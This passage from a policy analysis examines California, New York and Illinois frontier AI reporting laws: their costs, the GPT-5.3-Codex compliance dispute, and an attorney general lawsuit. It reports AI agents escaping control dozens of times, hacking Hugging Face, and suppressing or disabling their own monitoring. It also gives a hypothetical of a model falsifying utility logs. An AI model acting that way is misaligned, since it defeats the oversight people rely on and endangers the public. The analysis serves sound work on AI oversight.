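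Ten companies with five models each would be enough to reach the lower part of the first range, so the growth might mostly mean more transparency reports from the same developers. The research group Epoch AI says that any rule based on computing power will have to cope with many models or raise its threshold over time. The revenue threshold still exempts small companies from most of the duties, and large developers have no duty to report on their smaller models. SB 53 only encourages them to report incidents involving those models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

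### One cost, three companies

Opponents are right that a fixed cost weighs more on a small company. One way to estimate how much more is to start with the top of Rinehart's range for New York, 2,810 hours. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a cost study that California commissioned for its privacy rules, the total is about $283,000. AI companies may well pay more for legal and technical help, so the last column uses $395 an hour, the highest contractor's rate that Rinehart cites. That brings the total to $1.1 million, above even Wan's figure.

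| Annual revenue | Share of revenue at $283,000 | Share of revenue at $1.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| $500 million | 0.06% | 0.22% |
| $20 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0055% |

If all three companies had the same duties, the cost as a share of revenue would be a thousand times higher for the smallest than for the largest. A cost of 5.5% of revenue could turn a profit into a loss for a startup with thin margins.

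But the company with $20 million in revenue owes only the short transparency report and reports of any critical safety incidents. If these take 40 hours at the lawyer's wage, they would cost about $4,000, or 0.02% of revenue, a smaller share than the company with $500 million would pay.

Reporting therefore takes the largest share of revenue from a company that has just passed $500 million. Even if that company did all the work separately for each of the three states, at the higher price, it would spend $3.3 million, or about 0.7% of its revenue.

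Revenue is a poor measure for a startup that has raised a lot of money but sold almost nothing. This would matter under AB 1, whose threshold is $100 million a year in research and development spending. The $283,000 would be about 0.3% of that threshold. But the risk assessments AB 1 would require belong with the more expensive work OpenAI discussed.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* warned that the RAISE Act would "subject startups to the same burdens as Big Tech". That claim is not true of the final law. It described an earlier version, which covered developers based on their training spending and had no revenue threshold.

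Supporters exaggerated too. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project wrote that SB 53 "would impose no burden on smaller companies", but it does impose some on those that train frontier models.

Most AI startups have no reporting duties. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a company which only uses, licenses, hosts or builds on other people's models is not a frontier developer. A startup that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it also seems to fall outside New York's definition, which covers only companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than the threshold amount of computing power. These limits address much of the concern in ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), in which the technology think tank argued that reporting to BIS could burden open-source projects most, because they often have no clear owner. A loose collective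 that trained a frontier model from scratch would still have to work out who files.

The laws could also affect small developers indirectly, for instance through their investors. The revenue threshold includes the revenue of a company's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls it, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. A startup controlled by a large technology company is therefore a large developer from its first frontier model. A startup with no sales also appears to qualify if its controlling investor controls another business with $600 million in revenue. An ordinary minority stake shouldn't have this effect.

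Customers may matter more, because once every large developer has a published framework, a bank choosing between models may ask a small developer for one too. The small developer would then write one to win the contract, and the first row of the table would become roughly accurate. This effect is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the effect of the security questions that big customers were already asking, and none of the cost estimates measures it.

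The claim that regulation creates a "moat" is stronger when applied to OpenAI's proposal for a tougher SB 53. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that required monitoring and security during development would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" if the rules eventually covered more companies, though he thought such protections might be necessary. His company specializes in AI control systems, so he has some stake in the subject, but probably no interest in opposing such rules. OpenAI itself had told Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

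As written, the laws give a frontier developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue a slight cost advantage over its larger rivals. A law that required expensive testing and covered startups could easily put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The lobbying over SB 53 is weaker evidence of whom reporting laws favor. The big technology companies' trade associations opposed the bill, which is odd if they expected it to keep competitors out. Anthropic and some small AI companies, including Elicit, supported it, but small companies that don't train frontier models lose nothing by doing so.

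### What is left after the European paperwork

The European Union sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure. A model large enough for the state laws therefore also falls under the European rules if the developer offers it in Europe.

CSIS compared the state bills with the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and found that all of them require developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The EU code also covers dangers that the state bills leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. A company that has prepared the EU documents has therefore done most of the difficult work for the state bills and can reuse much of the text.

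Some work remains:

- checking the European risk assessment against the states' definition of catastrophic risk;
- summarizing the risks of internal use;
- filing incident reports on the states' deadlines, which differ from Europe's;
- registering in New York and Illinois;
- paying for the Illinois audit, since the EU's AI Act does not require third-party evaluations.

Apart from the audit, a small legal and policy team can do this work. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, said that it "will not require many changes" to what the vast majority of AI companies were already doing. The final version is lighter than the one he was defending, so he is probably right about companies with European documentation. A developer that stays out of Europe and has never published a safety policy would have to start from scratch, and Rinehart's range may be a fair guide for that company.

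### The missing figures

The most useful number would be the hours a large developer spends on state reports beyond what it would have done anyway. Companies have been subject to SB 53 since January 2026, so they could now work this out. Calculating it from Rinehart's gross figures would require knowing how much of the work companies already did voluntarily or to meet European requirements.

Two other costs are not yet known. Large developers will learn the size of New York's fee when the state assesses it, and the price of an Illinois audit will become clear once auditors start bidding for the work. The audit could easily cost a company more than writing its reports.

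Writing the reports probably takes one or two people at a large developer and a few days a year at a smaller frontier developer. The $283,000 estimate is uncertain, but it would have to be almost 18 times too low for the paperwork to cost 1% of the revenue of a company that had just qualified as a large developer.

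## Whether the reports are accurate and change what companies do

Reports that cost little to produce are still not worth requiring if they are wrong, or if companies would have behaved the same way without them. SB 53's first year has produced a public dispute over one model and a lawsuit by the state, but very little systematic evidence on either point. Researchers have learned more about mandatory disclosure by studying factories, mines and restaurants.

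### The first year of SB 53

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing on the Hugging Face break-in that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local. If she couldn't tell, few people outside Cal OES could. She also said that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the legislature passed it. A company that had filed no incident reports might therefore have been complying.

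Cal OES explained why the break-in fell outside the law, but Mission Local's account doesn't give the number of reports the agency has received. The agency's first annual report, due in 2027, will contain only aggregated information about incidents, and the statute doesn't require it to cover the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. If Cal OES reports no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing happened, the companies decided that nothing qualified, or someone failed to report an incident.

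The public documents are easier to check. Published assessments have so far mostly graded either the law itself or frameworks that companies wrote before it took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies set no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate and no capability level at which they would pause development.

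These scores don't measure compliance. A framework that scored 8% might satisfy SB 53, because the statute lists topics and leaves the standards to the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks differ in their thresholds, testing frequency, and commitments. For example, some companies' commitments include deleting a model's weights, while others' go only as far as pausing development, and both kinds of company could be obeying the law.

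Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) graded the statute against a set of principles for AI and concluded that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". That description fits the frameworks, but it fits the transparency reports less well, because large developers must also summarize the results of their risk assessments in them.

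A compliance study would check each large developer's framework against the ten required topics, then compare the date and contents of every transparency report with the model's release. Researchers could do this from public documents, but they could not use those documents to find out whether a company had done what it described.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework rates models by the danger their abilities pose. In it, the company promises not to release a model rated "high" in any risk area without first putting safeguards in place, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI was more tentative in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*,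 writing that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but was treating it as if it did.

OpenAI's safeguards against people misusing the model included automated monitoring and restricted access to its most advanced capabilities. The framework also required safeguards to prevent a model with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against such behavior (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If the group was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore state law.

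OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It read the framework as requiring the extra protection only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

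Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an older and less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

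The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and has apparently announced no action over the release since. Nobody knows whether a court would accept OpenAI's reading. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would not settle the question, because it covers what a company says about its framework, not a failure to follow it.

The complaint about timing seems the strongest. A large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish and justify the change. But if the company calls the change a clarification, it can announce its new interpretation of the framework in the same document it publishes to launch the model.

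The Midas Project could make its case without a leak by comparing the rating OpenAI gave the model, the safeguards its framework linked to that rating, and the safeguards described in the system card. OpenAI had published such documents before any state required them, so SB 53 did not make this comparison possible. The law added the threat of a penalty, which gave OpenAI a reason to answer. OpenAI's defense depended on how long the model could work alone, which outsiders still couldn't check.

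They had even less information in July. After the break-in, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's unreleased model appeared to have met the framework's criteria for "critical" cyber capability, and that OpenAI therefore had to have safeguards in place before continuing development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. The framework was public, but OpenAI didn't owe the public a transparency report on an unreleased model, so Calvin had to ask whether the company disputed the rating.

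### A lawsuit under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*), not under SB 53's own penalty clause. SB 53 could still matter in the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

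Bonta probably chose the older laws because they allow stronger remedies than SB 53. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). SB 53 offers only a capped penalty, which would be trivial for OpenAI.

Some of the allegations would still suit a case under SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified,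 and pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since July.

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under Cal OES's reading of SB 53, few of these events would have required a report unless somebody was hurt. The state learned the number because its lawyers were investigating.

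*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered even subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, the state can't expect much candor in a summary whose contents the company largely chooses.

An honest company can also report the wrong thing, because it can describe only what its monitoring catches. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack days later, from Hugging Face. By Boone's account, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. According to Johnson, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompt instructions to restrain them.

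### Why a company might test less

The quarterly summaries cover only the assessments of internal use that a company has chosen to make, so SB 53 can reward a company for making fewer. Suppose a company wonders whether its newest agents could switch off the software that monitors them. If it never runs a test, it has nothing to report. If it runs one and the result is reassuring, it can add a favorable sentence to a confidential summary. If the result is alarming, the company has to report it, may have to add protections under its own framework, and has created a record that a prosecutor can subpoena.

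Private plaintiffs may also use a company's frank statements against it in court. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings, including the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, but a private plaintiff could quote a published risk assessment in a similar suit.

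Companies have good reasons to test anyway. Escaped agents are expensive and embarrassing, and a company can't fix a weakness it hasn't found. SB 53 also requires each framework to cover risks from internal use, so a company whose framework promises quarterly tests breaks the law if it skips one. But each company writes its own framework, so the requirement gives little protection if the company commits to few tests.

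### Why a company might promise less

The more precise a framework is, the easier it is to prove that the company has broken it. These invented sentences could all appear in a framework:

| Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| "We assess cyber risk as appropriate." | Almost nothing, since the company decides what is appropriate |
| "We test every frontier model for cyber capability before release and publish the result." | Whether the transparency report contains a result |
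| "We will not use a model above level X in-house without safeguard Y." | Whether the company made the promise, but not whether it kept it |

A company's lawyers would prefer the first sentence, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would strengthen their case. OpenAI could defend itself because its wording was arguably ambiguous. It also got into trouble partly because it had cautiously rated the model "high" before it had definitive evidence. If it had waited, the Midas Project would have had a weaker complaint. It would be bad if developers learned from this to give their models lower ratings.

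A company could also put its more ambitious commitments in a voluntary document, which it can abandon without breaching the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic has published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two such documents still couldn't make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either.

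Companies also have some reasons to be specific. New York requires them to describe each topic "in detail", and customers and journalists may notice a framework that contains nothing definite. There is no good public evidence yet that SB 53 has led any company to test less or write more vaguely. Researchers could look for such evidence by counting the promises that specify a test, a threshold or a date in each developer's 2025 framework and in its later versions.

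### Possible remedies

Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments. They would also let companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that a company that looks hard for problems isn't punished for finding them.

Minimum requirements seem necessary. If they listed particular tests, an agency would have to revise them, because they could go out of date, as Bailey warned about statutes of this kind. Whether to allow anonymous reports is harder to decide, because officials who don't know which company had an incident can't ask it questions or check whether it followed its framework. Anonymous reports would work best for near misses that the whole industry can learn from, but named reports would still be necessary for serious events.

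The obvious remedy for vague promises is to require more detail, and Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among California's early design choices. A useful rule would require a company to state, for each commitment, what evidence would show that it had kept it.

Audits need such a rule too. ARI complained in 2025 that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce SB 53. Illinois's auditors will be more systematic. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can find violations only if the framework makes definite commitments, so audits could make vague wording even more attractive to companies. AB 1 would address the incentive to test less by making assessments compulsory before internal use.

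### Scores without a legal duty

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclosed just before SB 53 took effect. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. The researchers suggested that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

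Part of the drop came from the researchers adding harder indicators and new companies to the index. Even so, the drop gives little reason to hope that public scoring alone will make developers steadily more open.

The next scores will be a poor test of SB 53. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models after release. SB 53 requires almost no disclosure on these topics, so a developer could comply fully and still score badly. A fairer test would use only the indicators that match SB 53's requirements, and compare large frontier developers with companies the law doesn't cover.

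### Factories, mines and restaurants

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals each year to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by nearly half in a little over a decade, which supporters of disclosure often cite as a success.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the factories' reports with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors. Large reported drops in emissions did not always match the readings. The researchers also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural collections of data, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The numbers reported for lead and nitric acid did not follow the expected pattern. This suggests that some of the reported improvement did not happen,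 though it doesn't prove that any particular factory lied. The researchers could compare the reports with measured pollution because the government had its own monitors.

Mine safety offers clearer evidence that disclosure can change behavior. A 2010 federal law required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records. The records were already on a government website, so the law only made them more visible to investors. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while labor productivity fell by about 0.9%. Disclosure seems to have made people safer with only a small loss of productivity. However,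 the citations came from federal inspectors, so owners weren't judging their own compliance.

Restaurant hygiene grades, once the standard example of successful disclosure, may not have reduced illness. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their health inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more data and found no good evidence that grading had reduced illness. It found that a salmonella outbreak had raised the number of cases in Southern California before grading began, which made the later decline look like an effect of the policy.

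Anyone who studies SB 53 could make the same mistake. If AI incidents fall in 2027 after the wave of 2026, reporting may have helped, but developers would probably have fixed their test environments without it.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

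The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report errors to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

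Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training have also improved, and nobody has run a controlled test of how many crashes the reports prevented. Because pilots choose whether to file, the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. The program does show that many people will report their own mistakes when the reader can't punish them and filing gives them some protection.

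### When the reader is a state office

The results from mines are much stronger evidence for public disclosure than for confidential disclosure. Investors can sell shares in a dangerous mining company, and a bank that reads a weak safety framework can buy its AI elsewhere. The officials at Cal OES who read a confidential summary aren't choosing a supplier, and SB 53 gives them no power to order a change. A company therefore has less to fear from an unflattering summary than from an unflattering system card, so it may be more candid in the summary but has less reason to improve.

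The closest model for the confidential reports is aviation, where the people who read the reports mainly look for patterns and warn others. The states have copied aviation's confidentiality but not its reduced penalties for those who come forward. In 1975, pilots were wary of reporting to an agency that could penalize them. Illinois has the same arrangement, since the incident report goes directly to the attorney general, who can sue the company that sent it.

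A full waiver of penalties would be too generous to a company that had ignored its own framework for months. The states could follow the FAA and protect prompt reports of unintentional failures, but not concealment or deliberate violations. Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake. If an official described an escape by hundreds of coding agents, readers would know that it happened at one of a handful of companies.

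A state office also has no equivalent of the air monitors that exposed the factories' figures. It can compare a company's latest summary with earlier ones and with the company's public system cards, and ask about any contradictions. If a company made the same mistake in all of these documents, officials could detect it only through someone else's tests, because none of the three laws gives a state office access to a model to run its own.

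## Whether states can protect the information and use it

A state office that asks developers for candid reports has to keep those reports secure and understand them well enough to act on them. The three legislatures put real effort into confidentiality but did much less to make sure that anyone would use the reports.

### Who may see a report

Anyone can normally request a state agency's records, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries, and employees' reports of danger. The exemption has no end date in the text on CounselStack, so a journalist would have no right to a 2026 incident report even in 2040. The Illinois General Assembly exempted the same documents, along with any unredacted audit report or auditor's notes that reach the state.

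New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting error. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts internal-use summaries filed under section 1421 from disclosure, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the clause as the legislature meant it, and New York's records law also has a general exemption for trade secrets. Neither New York nor Illinois lists registration statements as exempt, so someone could obtain the names of a private developer's owners unless a general exemption applied.

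A developer has the right to redact trade secrets only from the documents it publishes. It hardly needs that right for a confidential summary, because it largely decides what the summary contains.

The rules for passing reports to other officials differ more:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Any government body | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
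| Who may receive internal-use summaries | No one listed | Any government body | No one listed |
| Trade secrets and security risks when sharing | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |

CalMatters reported that California's legislators and governor will receive the incident reports, but the statute permits Cal OES and the attorney general to send them without requiring it.

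California's attorney general can sue a developer that misstates its risks in an internal-use summary, but SB 53's limits on these summaries leave him no clear way to see one. He could probably subpoena a summary, but he would first need some reason to suspect a misstatement. Illinois's act avoids this problem by treating the attorney general's staff as possible readers. In New York, DIGIT must consider sending the summaries to the attorney general.

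### What a leak would reveal

These offices don't receive some of the most sensitive material, so it can't leak from them. Developers keep the unredacted versions of their frameworks and transparency reports. Even the Illinois audit reaches the state with redactions, so neither a hacker who stole the agency's copy nor the officials who are supposed to oversee the company would learn much from it beyond what is already on the developer's website.

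An incident report would also be of little use to a thief. In the water utility example, the developer could write, "On May 3 a model working for a water utility changed the chemical dosing and falsified its logs." The state's form requires little more than that, and a competitor would learn nothing from it about how to build a model. If the report got out, the developer might lose customers or face a lawsuit, but that wouldn't make the incident a trade secret. The report would be dangerous if it described a weakness that hadn't been fixed, but the developer can leave out the method and amend the report after fixing the problem.

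The internal-use summaries are much more attractive to a spy, because they concern models that nobody outside the company has used. A competitor could learn which abilities had improved sharply and how close a model was to release, and a thief could learn which controls were failing. If ten companies each filed a summary with three states every three months, each state would receive 40 a year, and a thief would need to break into only the least secure state's system to get them.

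A leaked warning from an employee could harm the employee who wrote it. California lets officials pass these warnings to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, officials must weigh trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. These listed factors don't include the risk that a recipient could identify the employee.

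### State agencies have lost data before

Villasenor's warning about hackers rested on a federal breach, but state offices have had their own, including offices with a part in these laws:

- In April 2021 attackers used ransomware against the Illinois attorney general's office, which will receive incident reports from January.
- In June 2022 California's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons.
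- In December 2022 attackers got into the network of California's Department of Finance.

None of these cases involved AI filings, and an office can guard a few dozen documents more closely than a database that hundreds of employees use. But a state may be unable to keep the information confidential even if it promises to.

New York's Department of Financial Services has more relevant experience than the other recipients. It holds confidential examination reports on banks, and since 2017 it has required financial companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the RAISE Act. This experience is some reason for confidence in its procedures, but it is weaker evidence about its security, because a regulator may not know that someone has copied a file.

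The statutes contain few security requirements. California and Illinois require "all necessary precautions" and limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". New York requires only "all reasonable precautions" and limits access to staff "authorized to know". None of the three acts requires encryption, sets a date for deleting old summaries, or requires the state to tell a developer that someone has stolen its filing. A developer would badly want to know about a theft if the filing described a working way around its monitoring. Fixing these gaps would cost little, and an office could adopt most of the fixes without new legislation.

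### An emergency agency and a financial regulator

Cal OES placed its reporting portal under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's work on cyber threats. This makes sense for an incident in progress. If a model tampers with a water supply, an emergency agency already knows whom to call at the utility and the hospitals.

Studying a quarterly risk summary is a different job. The two posts in the governor's budget for Cal OES would cost about $309,000 each, and experienced researchers at the leading AI companies can earn far more. But Cal OES has attracted at least one person who knows the field, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues while he was at the University of Oxford.

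Cal OES has new staff, but SB 53 gives it no general power to expand the reports or demand answers to follow-up questions. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Senator Wiener told legislators that the attorney general would "no longer have the authority to issue regulations" either. Cal OES officials read the incident reports, but the Department of Technology makes the yearly recommendations for changing the law.

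Ziosi and colleagues write that the "trust but verify" approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". SB 53 does this only weakly, because Cal OES can compare documents but can't compel a developer to explain a discrepancy between them.

DIGIT, in New York, is newer and was still hiring in 2026, when Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee. It is unclear how large it will become. The fee on large developers will fund it, so it can grow without competing with schools and hospitals for tax revenue.

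DIGIT's rulemaking power is its main advantage over Cal OES. DIGIT could use it, for instance, to require a developer to explain within 30 days how a model got out of its test environment and what the company had changed since. The contacts named in a developer's registration are responsible for receiving DIGIT's questions, but the act doesn't expressly require them to answer.

DIGIT is part of a bank regulator but has much weaker powers. The department can send examiners into a bank and ultimately close it, but the act does not let DIGIT reject an AI developer's registration because it considers a model dangerous.

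Like California, Illinois uses an emergency agency, and its act lacks a general rulemaking clause like New York's. But the act funds the work through fees, and starting in 2028 the agency will be able to read an outside audit.

Neither Cal OES nor New York's Department of Financial Services has long experience judging AI models. New York has given its office better tools, but Cal OES started a year earlier.

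### What happens if nobody reads them

A report is useful only if it leads someone to act differently. Suppose a summary states that AI agents switched off their monitoring in three of 10,000 runs during the last quarter. An emergency planner might see a tiny failure rate, but someone who had worked with such agents would ask whether the three runs had a common cause, whether the agents knew about the monitoring, and whether the newest model did it more often than the last one. If nobody asks, the report changes nothing, even though the developer spent time writing it and the state now has to keep it secret.

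Arnold and Llerena write that if reports sit in an agency with little authority, the public bears the cost of reporting "without most of the benefit". The Reason Foundation raises a similar concern from a more business-friendly viewpoint in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It objects that quarterly summaries are due even when nothing has changed, and warns that they could become "a bureaucratic sludge" that buries the real risks unless Cal OES analyzes and shares the summaries. The objection to the schedule is a little unfair, since a California developer can choose a different reasonable one, but the warning about analysis is sound. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California working group's report, told CalMatters that SB 53's effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they get.

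All three statutes require the state to review incident reports from developers and permit it to review reports from the public. The statutes don't require anyone to review the internal-use summaries, so an official could leave all 40 unread and still comply with the law.

Expertise is a bigger constraint than time, at least for now, because the workload is small. Forty summaries a year is less than one a week, which two qualified people could read closely. Incident reports should also be rare while Cal OES reads the definition as narrowly as it did in August. Mission Local noted that SB 53 didn't cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

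Wider incident reporting would change that. If OpenAI had owed a report for each of the 80 or more times it reportedly lost control of its agents, it alone would have sent at least twice as many documents as ten companies send in a year of quarterly summaries. If legislators expand the list of incidents without expanding the office, its staff could end up knowing less, because they would have less time for the few cases that matter.

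### Summaries that stay where they are

Arnold and Llerena find it "confusing" that some states limit the sharing of internal-use summaries. They argue that writing a summary is most of the work, so sharing it with more qualified readers adds little burden as long as it stays confidential. These summaries are also the reports most likely to contain something that matters for national security, such as a surprising advance in automated AI research, or deceptive behavior that falls short of a reportable incident. States often lack the expertise to handle such findings, and the federal government would usually take the lead.

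The legislatures' limit is understandable, because companies are more likely to be frank with a few officials than in a document that unknown people may later read. The limit may also be looser than it looks, because California's statute restricts access to "personnel with a specific need to know" without stating whose personnel. A lawyer could argue that this includes a federal analyst helping Cal OES. But the legislature listed the bodies that may receive incident reports and did not do the same for the summaries, so a cautious official would probably not share the summaries outside the agency.

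The lists also leave out companies. If one developer reports that its agents have found a way to disable a common monitoring tool, other developers that use the tool need to hear about it quickly. An official could perhaps describe the weakness to them without handing over the report, but the statutes provide no procedure for this. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

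New York will make the limits in California and Illinois much less important. From January 2027, a large developer whose models operate in all three states must send each of them the same kind of summary. California and Illinois may keep their copies confidential, but New York's DIGIT can send its copy to any government body it chooses. A company that wants to keep a finding from federal officials can't rely on California's restriction if it has also reported the finding to New York. It might respond by writing every summary as if any government body could read it, so Cal OES would also receive a less candid version.

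### A channel between the states

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's broad wording helps explain this proposal. Like Arnold and Llerena, Narayan is most concerned about models that companies run only internally.

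One well-protected channel is safer than a series of emails. State financial regulators are used to sharing files on companies that operate in many states, and DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, so its department should be familiar with such systems.

Most of the benefit would go to states without a frontier AI law. California and Illinois will already have their own summaries from the same companies, although they could compare versions to see whether a developer had told New York something it left out elsewhere. A state like Texas, which gets details only after a complaint, would learn far more.

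DIGIT would also have to protect what it learned. New York can exempt a report from its own records law, but not from the laws of Texas or any other state that receives a copy. Federal agencies are covered by a separate records law, which has an exemption for confidential business information. DIGIT would need each recipient to promise in writing to keep the information confidential, and would probably need some evidence that the recipient could do so. Sending every summary to all 49 other states would be reckless, since most of them have nobody to analyze it. It would be better to send particular findings to offices that can act on them. Cal OES and the Illinois agency might need special permission to use the platform because they aren't financial regulators.

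Some useful information will come from abroad. Arnold and Llerena point out that the European AI Office will soon receive reports under the EU's AI Act, which lets it share information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements. National governments normally sign these agreements, so a state office would probably get European reports only through the federal government. Arnold and Llerena also recommend drawing on the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute.

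### What the public gets once a year

California's annual reports on incidents are due to begin in January 2027. Cal OES must anonymize and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters notes that the public won't learn which models were involved.

The records exemption doesn't cover this report, so the public should be able to get a copy.

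Aggregation works well for traffic accidents, because a table of 10,000 crashes can show which junctions are dangerous, but it works less well for a handful of AI incidents. An entry such as "two cases of deception" would do little to help someone trying to find out how models get past their controls. If Cal OES added enough detail to make the cases useful, readers might be able to identify the company.

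Even so, Cal OES could publish more than a single number, including how many reports came from companies and how many from the public, how many it judged to fall short of the definition, how many involved a model in internal use, and how long companies took to file. If the public had sent 30 credible tips and companies none, legislators would have good reason to look into it.

The yearly reports from New York and Illinois start later than California's but can include more. The two offices may add any information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, a power California's statute does not give, and may recommend changes to the law. DIGIT could use this power to describe in general terms what the internal-use summaries had shown, as long as it protected secrets.

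### The experts outside

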